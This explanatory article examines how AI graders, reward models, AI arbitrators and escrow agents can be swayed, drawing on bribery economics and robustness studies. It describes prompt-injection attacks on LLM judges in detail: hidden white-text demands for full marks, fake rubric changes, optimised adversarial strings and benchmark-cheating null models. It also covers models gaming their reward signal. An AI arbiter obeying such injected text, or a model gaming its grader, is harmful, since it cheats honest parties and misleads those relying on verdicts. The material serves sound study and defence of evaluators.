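# Incorruptibility in AI arbiters, graders and escrow agents

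## What AI arbiters do and who gains by swaying them

An AI arbiter is an AI system whose verdict decides something between parties with a stake in it, which may be people, companies or other AI systems. AI arbiters mark exams, score other AI models' answers during training, draft decisions in legal disputes, and determine whether money in escrow (held by a neutral party until agreed conditions are met) goes to the seller or back to the buyer. Most newer ones are large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to continue the text they receive.

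Teachers, referees, arbitrators and escrow companies used to do all of this work, and some of them took bribes or gave in to flattery. Replacing them with software removes the person who might want a bribe, but people who want a different verdict can still look for ways to sway the software that have nothing to do with the merits of their case.

### Four roles

Machines have marked tests for years. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that an automated engine alone scored about 90 percent of the student essays on the state's tests in 2025. For the new tests in spring 2026, the contractor expected to send about a quarter of the responses to people, mainly the unusual and borderline ones. State officials say the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT. Schools care enough about such scores to spend money contesting them. In 2024, the Dallas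 school district in Texas asked for human rescoring of 4,600 machine-marked tests, and about 44 percent came back with higher scores. This figure is not an estimate of the machine's error rate, because Dallas paid $50 for every test whose score did not improve and so had good reason to submit only those likely to gain.

A language model that scores, compares or ranks submissions is called a grader, or LLM judge. AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, gave one AI-written review to each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, as Biswas, Wagstaff and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. A review is only one input to the acceptance decision, but authors would still prefer a positive one. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading systems, in versions current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology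 essays. The systems gave the same degree class as human markers about half the time, and the researchers complained that the systems rewarded "style over substance".

The second role is less visible. A reward model is a model whose scores serve to train another model. In the usual method, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which answer they prefer. They then fit a model that gives every answer a number, r, such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

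P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one, and when one leads by 2 points, about 88 people in 100 should prefer it. In the last step, the model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the trained model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. Developers can also have a language model, instead of a person, choose between the two answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls this learning from AI feedback and lists it among the main uses of LLM judges.

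A model in training can gain by swaying its grader without wanting anything or containing any representation of the grader. If padded answers score higher, training produces a model that pads its answers.

In the third role, the arbiter works on legal disputes. The American Arbitration Association, for instance, offers an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued on documents alone. The AI drafts an award for a human arbitrator to revise and sign (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*).

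Escrow agents are the fourth kind of arbiter. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in live use on Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform where AI agents hire and pay one another. Two agents sign terms, the payment and the finished work go into escrow, and a specialised evaluator agent checks the work against the terms to decide where the money goes. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version for the Ethereum blockchain. Once the provider has submitted the work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it, and the client cannot withdraw the money alone. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone may trigger a refund to the client. Under the draft, the evaluator need not be an AI and can even be the client. In the demonstration code of Circle's *How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts* (2025), an AI compares the work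 with the written contract, and its approval triggers the payment with no person involved in that last step.

### The common structure

All four jobs have the same parts. Parties submit answers, essays, pleadings, documents or messages. An authority sets the criteria, the model returns a verdict, and the verdict determines who gets something of value.

| Role | Who submits | Who sets the criteria | What the verdict moves | Who pays for a corrupt verdict |
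|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Students, authors | Exam board, conference | Marks, places | Other candidates, each a little |
| Reward model | The model in training | Its developer | Training updates | The trained model's later users |
| AI arbitrator | Claimant and respondent | Arbitration body, contract, law | Rights, sums owed | The other side, in full |
| Escrow agent | Client and provider | The terms of the job | Money already set aside | The other side, in full |

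The last column bears on whether anyone will notice that the AI was swayed. A company that loses an arbitration has good reason to search the file for foul play. A thousand candidates who each drop one place because another candidate's essay fooled the grader have very little reason to look, and the users of a badly trained model may never learn that a score was wrong.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, write the act of judging as a function. With the subscripts dropped it is

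R = P(X, C)

X is the submissions. C is the context of the evaluation, which consists of the instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the interaction so far. P is the model with its trained parameters, and R is the verdict, which may be a score, label, ranking or choice, with or without reasons.

The parties write X, and a developer makes P. The authority is supposed to write C, but C includes the history of the interaction, so a party that is allowed to talk to the arbiter also writes part of C. A reward model may have hardly any written C, because fitting the model to people's choices has put the criteria in P.

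An AI arbiter can score one submission at a time, compare two, or rank several. Scoring one at a time gives each submission an absolute mark, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes is necessary for rubric-based marking and reward modelling. An arbiter's judgments can be inconsistent. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a model that scores one answer 5 and another 4, but does not pick the first when comparing them side by side. A model may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

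The choice between these settings affects how a party might cheat. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) collects the trade-offs from earlier work. Pairwise comparison agrees better with human judgment because the model can compare each answer with the other, but the order of the two can sway the result, so careful users run both orders. Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which rules out the usual sorting shortcuts and means every pair must be compared. For 1,000 essays, that is 499,500 pairs, or 999,000 calls to the model with both orders, against 1,000 calls for single scoring. Pairwise judging is more swayed by surface traits such as length and tone. Single scoring is easier to fool with text written for that purpose, though the evidence for this dates from 2024 and comes from older models. Pairwise comparison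 and ranking also put one party's text in the same prompt as its rival's, where it can affect how the model reads both.

### One stream of text

A teacher who has the marking guide and the essay as separate documents will not mistake a sentence in the essay for a change to the guide. A language model can make this mistake because its software joins the instructions and the submission into a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which the model computes which token is likely to come next. Labels can mark where the essay begins, but they are also text in that sequence.

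Prompt injection is text inside a submission that the arbiter treats as an instruction instead of as material to be judged. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. David C compares this with an older flaw in which databases ran commands that attackers had typed into web forms. Engineers fixed that flaw by making databases treat such input only as data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. Training a model to put its real instructions first, or marking the untrusted text, makes attacks harder, but he warns against any product that promises to stop them.

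He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between two developers, that a model reading a party's text should have no more powers than that party. This is sensible advice for an assistant that sorts e-mail, but an arbiter can't fully follow it, because its job is to read what the parties wrote and then do something that neither may do alone.

Sycophancy is a different weakness, which a party can exploit without hidden text or orders to the arbiter. It is a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever is speaking to it, without new evidence. Part of it probably comes from the training method described above, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their choices passes that preference on. A party can exploit this tendency by insisting that it is right, mentioning its long experience or sounding hurt. In an ordinary chat, the person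 who hears the flattering answer is usually the one it harms, but in a dispute the two parties want opposite things, so whatever the arbiter concedes to please one is a loss to the other.

### A $200 dispute, 10,000 times over

In a hypothetical case, a buyer pays $200 for a coffee machine on an online marketplace, and the machine does not work. The buyer says it arrived broken; the seller says the buyer broke it. The marketplace holds the $200 in escrow while both sides send statements and photographs. An AI arbiter applies the marketplace's rules and either refunds the buyer or pays the seller. The arbiter decides 10,000 such cases, worth $2 million in total. Each has a different buyer, but one large seller appears in 1,000 of them.

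Suppose somebody finds a trick that raises a party's chance of winning by an amount d. If the trick costs c to develop and works in k cases, each worth V, it pays when

k × d × V > c

If d is 30 percentage points, the trick is worth 1 × 0.3 × $200, or $60, to a single buyer, which is less than an afternoon's work would cost. It is worth $60,000 to the large seller. Buyers can close the gap if one of them publishes the trick and the rest copy it. Reusing or sharing a trick gains much less with human arbitrators, since a bribe affects only the cases of the person who takes it. The calculation assumes that the trick keeps working and that nobody notices, but a seller who suddenly wins far more often in 1,000 cases leaves a pattern that the marketplace could find.

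The most obvious way to corrupt a verdict is through the submission. A statement can contain an injected instruction, or it can merely resemble a strong case, with confident prose and neat headings. If the arbiter questions the parties, they can also pressure it, flatter it or offer a side payment, meaning some benefit to the arbiter or to whoever controls it in return for the verdict. Freysa, a 2024 game in which players paid for each attempt to persuade an AI agent to release its prize fund, was a public test of this approach.

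Parties can also sway an arbiter through its training signal, though this works more slowly. Suppose the marketplace trains its arbiter on ratings that both sides give each decision. The large seller files 1,000 ratings and a buyer files one. If winners rate decisions highly, the arbiter could come to favour the seller, even if no case file contains a message that an auditor would call an attack.

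Other attacks target the release of funds rather than the judgment. Someone who gets hold of the arbiter's account or signing key can order the payout directly. Delaying the verdict may also work. Under a rule like the one Crapis and colleagues propose, the buyer gets the money if the arbiter returns no verdict before the deadline, so a buyer with a weak case gains from any submission that stalls the system.

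The marketplace and the company that supplies the model can sway rulings without fooling the arbiter, because they control it. The marketplace picks the arbiter, writes its criteria and can replace it overnight, and it may earn its fees from sellers. The supplier can change the model. If a slightly stricter wording of what counts as proof of damage lowered buyers' chance of winning by 3 points, it would move $60,000 from buyers to sellers over the 10,000 cases. That is as much as the large seller's 30-point trick brings in, and in any one file it would look like an ordinary close call.

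## What incorruptibility requires and how it is measured

Economists modelled bribed inspectors and foremen long before anyone proposed an AI arbiter, and they worked out what has to be true for a bribe to work. Most of their models have a principal who wants something checked but cannot check it personally, a supervisor who does the checking, and an agent who would like the supervisor to report something else. In the coffee-machine disputes, the marketplace is the principal, the arbiter is the supervisor, and the buyer and the seller are both agents.

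### Bribed supervisors

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner, who sees only that the goods have gone out. If the engineer earns the same whatever the report says, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner gets the truth for an ordinary wage. But this works only if the owner can see everything that passes between engineer and worker. Once the worker can pay the engineer in secret, the engineer does best to report few faults, and the two share the gain. The owner then can't get information from the engineer at any price and might as well not hire one.

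Tirole admits that the example is extreme. If the owner later sees some result that depends on quality, such as returned goods, tying the engineer's pay to it restores some honesty. Hidden payments are mostly favours and loyalties rather than cash. For instance, foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers when management wanted to know what was going on in the shops. Tirole thinks organisations respond by keeping working relationships short and replacing the supervisor's discretion with impersonal rules.

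Agents who each hold information the others lack can also collude. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, worked out which contracts are collusion-proof, meaning that the agents gain nothing from a secret side deal. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, showed that when agents share a public good, a principal facing collusion loses nothing by offering only weakly collusion-proof contracts. The best of these contracts is still less efficient than what the principal could have had if the agents were unable to collude.

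Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, looked at pay. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, puts their argument into a formula. An official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers a bribe b, and the chance of getting caught is p. An honest official gets w. A corrupt one gets v if caught, and w + b if not. Honesty pays at least as well when

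w − v ≥ b × (1 − p) / p

If an official is offered a $1,000 bribe and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the job has to pay $9,000 more than any other to deter the official from taking it. Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for that sum, so that the official has something to forfeit, as with a bond, but earns no more than the market wage overall. But Olken notes that an employer who has already collected the fee gains by firing the official without cause.

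The field evidence partly supports the theory. When Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% for villages building roads in Indonesia, the share of spending on major items that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. The audits also led project heads and village officials to hire more of their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Olken cites a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of Buenos Aires hospitals, where better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only after the most intense phase of an anti-corruption drive had passed. Higher pay seems to reduce corruption when officials run some risk of getting caught, but not when that risk is high enough to deter them by itself.

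### What changes when the supervisor is a model

Most of these levers work only on people. A language model has no wage to lose and no other job to go to, so w and v do not apply to it. Finding out whether the threat of an audit changes a model's behaviour requires experiments.

In one respect an AI arbiter already has what Tirole wanted, because it costs the same to run whatever it decides and cannot keep a secret payment. The people who run it can still take bribes, however, and the model can give the wrong verdict without any payment. Tirole's engineer knows how many pieces are faulty and lies about it. The right contract can remove the engineer's reason for lying, but it cannot do the same for an arbiter that a party has fooled, because that arbiter is not lying.

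Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, give two reasons why a bribe that would suit both sides may still fall through: the enforcer can take the money and come back for more, and either side may misjudge what the other would accept. Someone who has found a sentence that fools an AI arbiter avoids both problems, because they don't have to trust anyone or agree on a price.

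Models are easy to copy, which makes a trick reusable but also lets testers repeat experiments in a way they never could with human judges. A tester can give a model the same file a thousand times, change one line, and run it a thousand times more, and the model will have no memory of the earlier runs. A human arbitrator would remember the first reading, which would spoil the second. Testers can therefore measure corruptibility directly from behaviour, without a theory of the arbiter's goals. Parties with access to the model, or a similar one, can run the same experiments for their own purposes.

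Rewards and penalties can still be useful, but they have to apply to the parties or to the arbiter's operator, who can post a bond much as jurors on some blockchain courts do.

### Two conditions

An arbiter is incorruptible to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its verdict must not change when someone adds material that is irrelevant to the merits, and it must change when someone adds evidence that ought to change it. In the notation R = P(X, C), where X is the submissions, C the instructions and criteria, and R the verdict, let u be a piece of irrelevant text and e a piece of decisive evidence. Then

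P(X + u, C) = P(X, C)

P(X + e, C) ≠ P(X, C), with the change going the way e points

Suppose the buyer's file contains a statement and a photograph of a coffee machine that won't switch on, and the arbiter has found for the seller. The verdict should stay the same if the buyer adds a line about having been a loyal customer for twelve years, but it should probably change if the buyer adds the courier's record of a crushed box. An arbiter that ignores the file and always pays the seller meets the first condition but not the second.

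Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the criteria. If the marketplace's rules give long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt, the customer's twelve years are evidence. Testers therefore have to decide before the test which additions should matter, or they will classify them based on how the arbiter responded.

Tests also have to allow for chance, because language models often give different verdicts on the same file from one run to the next. If 4% of verdicts change on a plain rerun and 10% change when the loyalty line is added, the line accounts for only about 6 of those 10 percentage points.

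An arbiter can pass one kind of test and fail the other in practice too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls for separate evidence on whether a grader's output is valid, how the grader behaves on clones, and how useful its verdicts are for their intended purpose. In the paper's 102-row study, the grader passed every clone test but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

### Accuracy, impartiality, consistency and correction

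Incorruptibility is different from accuracy, and the more accurate of two arbiters can be the easier one to corrupt. Suppose one arbiter decides 90% of ordinary disputes correctly but rules for anyone whose file includes a certain sentence, while another decides only 70% correctly but can't be swayed by anyone. If everybody who uses the sentence deserves to lose, the first arbiter's overall accuracy is 90% × (1 − s), where s is the share of files containing it. The first arbiter is more accurate until s passes about 22%. A marketplace might reasonably prefer it while the sentence is secret, but could regret the choice soon after somebody posts the sentence online and more people start using it.

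Impartiality is different from incorruptibility. An arbiter that favours sellers in close calls is partial even if no seller caused this. It may still meet the first condition if the leaning stays the same whatever the parties add. But some leanings are easy to exploit. If the arbiter prefers long statements, anyone who learns this can write a long one.

An arbiter that always pays the seller is perfectly consistent, because it gives the same verdict on the same file every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides the reliability of graders into four parts and measures each separately. The first is the validity of the judgments, measured by agreement with reference labels. The second is robustness to bias, which includes how often a verdict flips when the tester swaps the order of two answers. The third is whether several graders make independent errors. The fourth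 is whether someone can audit how a verdict came about, including what the system does when it cannot read the model's output. The main test covers eight models from the Qwen and MiniMax families.

Finally, an arbiter must yield to lawful correction, such as when the marketplace changes its rules or an appeal reverses a ruling. An arbiter that resisted either would be harder to corrupt but much more dangerous to rely on. Correction differs from corruption in who makes the change and by what route. A rule change should come from the authority, enter through C, leave a record and apply to later cases as well. If a seller writes in their statement that the rules have changed, that claim should have no effect, even if it is true.

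### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that tests both conditions. The software takes an existing set of answers, has a language model rewrite them, and checks how a grader scores the new versions. Some rewrites change only the blank lines, spacing or indentation, paraphrase the answer, or make it longer or shorter while keeping the same facts. These should not affect the grader's decision. In the "label flip" test, the rewrite keeps the topic and structure but clearly breaks the marking criteria, so the decision should change. The software also submits identical copies to measure how much verdicts vary by chance, and people can review the rewrites before the test begins.

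Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as graders. The material included school essays, which the graders scored from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE), and two sets of answers to harmful requests, which they mainly judged yes or no (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The figures below are the average percentage of verdicts that matched the expected verdict.

| What the grader received | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
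|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 38 | 68 | 83 |
| New layout, three versions | 35–53 | 50–62 | 73–83 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 72 | 58 |
| Longer version | 43 | 77 | 65 |
| Meaning reversed | not tested | 63 | 50 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no grader is reliable on every test and that, except on FORTRESS, changing the layout does more damage than paraphrasing. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. On the essays, the graders matched the expected mark only 38% of the time even when the text had not changed, so the scores of 35% to 53% after layout changes are little or no worse. HarmBench gives better evidence, since all three layout scores are lower than the score for identical copies. But each test had only about ten items, so one verdict moves a grader's score by about ten points.

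The scoring also mixes accuracy with robustness. The harness compares each verdict with the expected one, not with the grader's earlier verdict. A grader that misjudges an answer and then misjudges the reformatted copy in the same way therefore fails the layout test, even though the new layout didn't change its verdict.

The last row bears on the second condition. On FORTRESS, the graders recognised a reversed answer half the time, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. Problems with the rewrites may partly explain this. In a separate test on records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that the rewriting model was supposed to have turned into violations, mainly because the model's own safety training interfered.

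After those corrections, Claude Opus 4.5, which was used in place of Sonnet, missed 5 of the 16 violations, while each of the other three graders missed 2. Gemini also wrongly flagged a quarter of the clean records. Llama, by far the cheapest of the four, tied with GPT-4o for the best result here and tended to be the most reliable overall, so the more expensive graders were not more robust.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But even with newer models, the method is limited because nobody in these tests is trying to win. The tests measure the effect of accidental changes, such as extra blank lines, while a party with $200 at stake will look for whatever works.

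### Measures of attack

Researchers who study deliberate attacks mostly use four measures, and the choice among them can change the reported result considerably. For example, an arbiter might judge claims from 1,000 buyers who all deserve to lose, and wrongly pay 50 of them. A tester then adds the same irrelevant paragraph to every file and has the arbiter judge them again. This time, 80 of the claims it had rejected succeed and 10 of the 50 that had succeeded fail, so the arbiter now pays 120 buyers.

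| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Bad claims that the arbiter pays | 5% before, 12% after |
| Flip rate | Verdicts that change in either direction | 90 of 1,000, or 9% |
| Attack success rate | Rejected claims that the attack turns into payments | 80 of 950, or 8.4% |

The fourth measure, score inflation, applies to arbiters that give marks. If the paragraph lifts the average essay from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 6, the inflation is 0.8 points. A buyer deciding whether to use the paragraph cares about the net rise in the chance of winning, which here is 7 points. Some researchers would report an attack success rate of 12%, counting every attacked file that won, including the 40 that would have won anyway. Al Masoud and colleagues tabulate attacks reported with a mixture of these measures, so percentages from different studies are seldom comparable.

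All of them also depend on which attacks the tester tried. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, of which 98 never work and 2 always do. An attacker who finds either of those 2 will succeed every time, but the average success rate is only 2%, which makes the arbiter look fairly safe.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, searches for that maximum. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against such attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The general method was a loop that proposes attacks, scores them against the defended system, and keeps and revises the promising ones. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against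 two that relied on more careful prompt wording, a standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The defences protected chatbots and AI assistants, so the percentages don't carry over to arbiters, but the gap between fixed and adaptive testing probably does.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that an adaptive search was the strongest attack on four of five graders and reached a success rate of 73.8%. On the fifth, a small Llama model, a plain injected instruction succeeded slightly more often than the adaptive search (60.1% against 58.2%). The paper treats one minus the attack success rate as an estimate of robustness only for the attacks it tried and the procedure it followed, which is the right way to read any such figure.

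It helps if the tester also states what the attacker was allowed to do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a test of AI systems that use websites, gives its attacker up to 10 rounds of queries against each defended system. In some settings the attacker also sees the defence's explanations. This is a problem for arbiters because they often have to give the losing side their reasons, and that side can learn from them what to change next time.

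### Retries

If an attack works with probability q on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A manipulation that has a 2% chance of working on each try has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. A limit of 5 tries reduces that to just under 10%, so restricting resubmission gives a marketplace a lot of protection for very little money. But the limit gives no protection against a party who rehearses on a private copy of the model and submits only the version that worked.

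A buyer can get a bad claim accepted by refiling it, without attacking the arbiter. If an arbiter wrongly accepts 2% of bad claims at random, a buyer who can file the same bad claim 50 times has a 64% chance of having it accepted at least once. This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the arbiter always gives the same verdict on the same text, refiling the claim unchanged gains nothing, and the buyer has to vary the wording.

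The same effect distorts research in which a grader judges whether attacks on another model worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that such studies usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags even one of many outputs. With enough outputs, some of those flags will be mistakes. When the paper corrected for this, the success rates of several attack methods fell considerably. It recommends requiring several positive verdicts before counting a success. Some published attack success rates are therefore too high, even though tests with fixed attacks tend to give rates that are too low.

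### When an attack pays

The earlier inequality for the coffee-machine trick left out the cost of each use and the risk of a penalty. To include them, let q now be the net rise in the chance of winning, S the stake in each case, k the number of cases in which someone uses the trick, D the cost of discovering it, c the cost of each use, d the chance of detection per use and F the penalty. The trick pays when

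q × S × k > D + k × (c + d × F)

With illustrative values of q = 5%, S = $200, k = 10,000, D = $20,000 and c = 10 cents, the gain is $100,000 and the cost without penalties is $21,000. To make the trick unprofitable, the expected penalty d × F has to exceed $7.90 a case. The penalty F must therefore be more than $790 if the marketplace catches 1 use in 100, or more than $79 if it catches 1 in 10.

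At these figures, the trick would bring the large seller only $10,000 over 1,000 cases, half of what it cost to discover. Without penalties it takes about 2,020 cases to break even, so the most likely buyer of the discovery is someone who sells the trick to many parties. D hardly matters to such a person, because as k grows, the expected penalty needed approaches $9.90 a case whatever the value of D. Making an arbiter harder to crack therefore protects small markets better than large ones.

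The inequality still applies only if the trick keeps working after the marketplace detects it. If the marketplace closes the gap at the first detection, a trick with a 1% chance of detection per use lasts about 100 uses on average and earns about $990, far less than the $20,000 it cost. Even with no penalty, it would have to go undetected for about 2,000 uses to recover that cost. Quick repair is therefore more promising than heavy fines, provided the repair closes the gap. If a slightly different wording still works, the attacker can start again for only a fraction of D.

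Polinsky and Shavell assume that no fine can exceed the offender's wealth, which for an anonymous marketplace account may be little more than the $200 in escrow. They also show that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the expected penalty above the one for behaving honestly. Suppose the marketplace confiscates $200 whenever its detector flags a file, and the detector flags 5% of the files that contain the trick. If it also flags 1% of honest files, cheating adds $8 a case to the expected penalty, which is barely enough to deter it. If it flags 1.5% of honest files, cheating adds only $7 and is profitable again.

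Raising the penalty can also backfire. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, model an inspector who monitors pollution from a factory and may take its bribes, and find that a higher penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution. Polinsky and Shavell find that paying enforcers for each violation they report makes bribes less attractive but encourages them to frame innocent people. Similarly, if an AI arbiter automatically rules against the buyer whenever the file contains an injected instruction, the seller has a reason to hide one in a document the buyer is likely to submit.

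## Instructions hidden in what the arbiter reads

A party can attempt prompt injection with almost no effort. Adding one sentence to an essay or a pleading may be enough, and the party can hide it from human readers by using white text on a white page.

### How a sentence becomes a command

Suppose the seller in one of the coffee-machine disputes hides such a sentence at the bottom of a PDF statement. The marketplace's software first extracts the text from the file. Many extraction programs copy the characters but drop their colour and size, so a sentence that no person could see now looks like all the others. The software then adds the text to the same sequence of tokens as the arbiter's instructions.

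The model's developers have trained it on many examples to continue such a sequence by doing what the instructions in it ask. An order in the seller's statement has much the same form as an order from the marketplace, so it can also make compliant tokens more probable, including the verdict. Reversing the verdict takes a smaller shift in probability in a close case than in a clear one. If the arbiter would have given "refund" a probability of 60% and "pay the seller" 40%, the hidden sentence has to move only a little over 10 points from the first to the second.

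Developers also train newer models to prioritize the system prompt, a separate field for the operator's instructions, but the models only tend to do so, and nothing in the software enforces it.

An injection can be text in a submission that is written to look like part of the grader's instructions and criteria. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of attacks on automatic grading, uses five hand-written versions. One orders the grader to award full credit. The others claim that the rubric has changed, redefine the reference answer so that any response counts as correct, replace the exam question with a trivial one, or tell the grader that it is a lenient teacher. Another attack in the study adds 32 invented examples for the grader to imitate.

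### Attacking the verdict or the reasons

Most arbiters give reasons with their verdicts, and a party can aim at either. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, compared the two. Their graders chose the better of two answers, A and B, and the attacker could add a short string, δ, to the end of answer B. The attack on the verdict searches for the string that maximises

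P(B wins | A, B + δ) − P(A wins | A, B + δ)

The attack on the reasons searches for a string that makes approving words such as "accurate" more probable in the grader's explanation and disapproving words less probable. It also counts the probability that B wins, as one of several terms. In both attacks, a program starts from a random string, estimates which single-token changes would help most, keeps the best one and repeats.

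The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the grader changed its verdict to the answer with the added text.

| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Successful strings with their tokens shuffled | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Hand-written order or plea | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| String optimised for the reasons | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier optimised attack | 22.8 | 24.1 |
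| String optimised for the verdict | 31.2 | 32.4 |

The shuffled strings did little better than random ones, so the order of the tokens matters as well as the choice of tokens. Attacking the verdict directly worked about twice as well as attacking the reasons. However, this success rate counts only changed verdicts, so it doesn't measure how badly the attack on the reasons corrupted the explanations.

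A party can benefit from corrupting the AI's explanation as well as its verdict. A human arbitrator who reads the AI's draft award before signing it will immediately see that something is wrong if it favours B but all its reasons favour A, but may sign it if it gives fluent reasons for B. When a model writes its reasons before its verdict, it computes the verdict partly from those reasons, so whatever biases the reasons will tend to bias the verdict too.

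Both graders were tiny for language models, with 3 billion parameters each. Maloyan and colleagues did not check whether the attacks still worked with the two answers in the opposite order. The search also needs the grader's internal probabilities, which a party can get from a downloadable model but seldom from a commercial arbiter.

### From hand-written to optimised injections

The first injections were ordinary sentences written by hand. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) traces their spread to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants soon put white text in their CVs to fool screening software.

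In 2024, researchers began using programs to write the injected text. JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues, attacks a grader that picks the best answer from a list, and it treats the injection as an optimisation problem with three aims. The first is to make the grader output the verdict the attacker wants. The second is to do this wherever the attacker's answer appears in the list, because a party usually can't control the order. The third is to keep the added text reasonably natural, because filters easily catch gibberish. The program penalises each candidate string for falling short of each aim and looks for the string with the lowest weighted total. The aims conflict because the strings that influence a model most are often the least natural.

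The same year, Zheng and colleagues tested the extreme case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the question. The text answered none of the questions but was designed to confuse the grader, and it reached the top of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares each entrant's answers with those of a reference model. The grader processed each question separately, so it could not detect the repetition that a human marker would have noticed by the second answer.

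The graders fooled in both results are now several generations old, but the method still works. In October 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reported that an adaptive search succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small open model. Attacks developed on one open model also worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. A party who can't access the arbiter can therefore develop an attack on a free model and have a fair chance that it will work on the arbiter, at least if the arbiter is a similar open model. Attacks through the system prompt, which the operator can write in but the parties normally can't, worked considerably better than attacks through the submission.

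### How current graders respond

The Wharton School's Generative AI Labs ran one of the largest tests of injection in grading. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had each model mark 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers out of 10 on a five-part rubric. They set the rubric so that ordinary marks would fall near the middle of the scale, which left room for inflation to show. Each paper had one version without an injection and six with a demand for full marks, written as either a single sentence or a long paragraph and placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each model marked every version ten times.

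GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, raised its marks by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed theirs. Gemini 3 Pro mostly resisted too, but on the longer papers the long paragraph raised its marks by more than 10 points when it came at the beginning or in the middle, and had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to text at the end, so a party who doesn't know which model will do the marking can't be sure where to put the injection.

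Across the three newer model families, the average rise was 2.6 points, which Wanjura and colleagues consider negligible for most grading. That seems right for a typical essay. But for a candidate just below a pass mark, an extra quarter of a mark is worth having when it takes no effort and carries little risk.

An attacker runs little risk of being caught if the operator relies on the model to report injections. The newer models mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, did so in 0.1%. GPT-4o mini never did. The models reported the long paragraph less often than the single sentence (0.6% against 2.3%), but the long version ended by telling the model not to mention it, so in some trials the models may have kept quiet because they were told to. In the earlier inequality for when an attack is worthwhile, the chance of detection per use would be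 about 1 in 70 if the arbiter's own remarks were the only safeguard.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested a wider range of models and attacks. They hid each injection in tiny white type in the bottom corner of a paper's last page, converted the PDF to text as an automated reviewing tool would, and asked the model for a score out of 35 that mapped onto a decision. Some of the 15 attacks disguised the instruction with misspellings or symbols, some wrapped it in a harmless-looking side task such as debugging, and others invented endorsements. The eight open models reviewed 200 documents, including 30 conference templates with no scientific content, and the five commercial models reviewed 50.

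The table gives, for each model, the attack that worked best against it.

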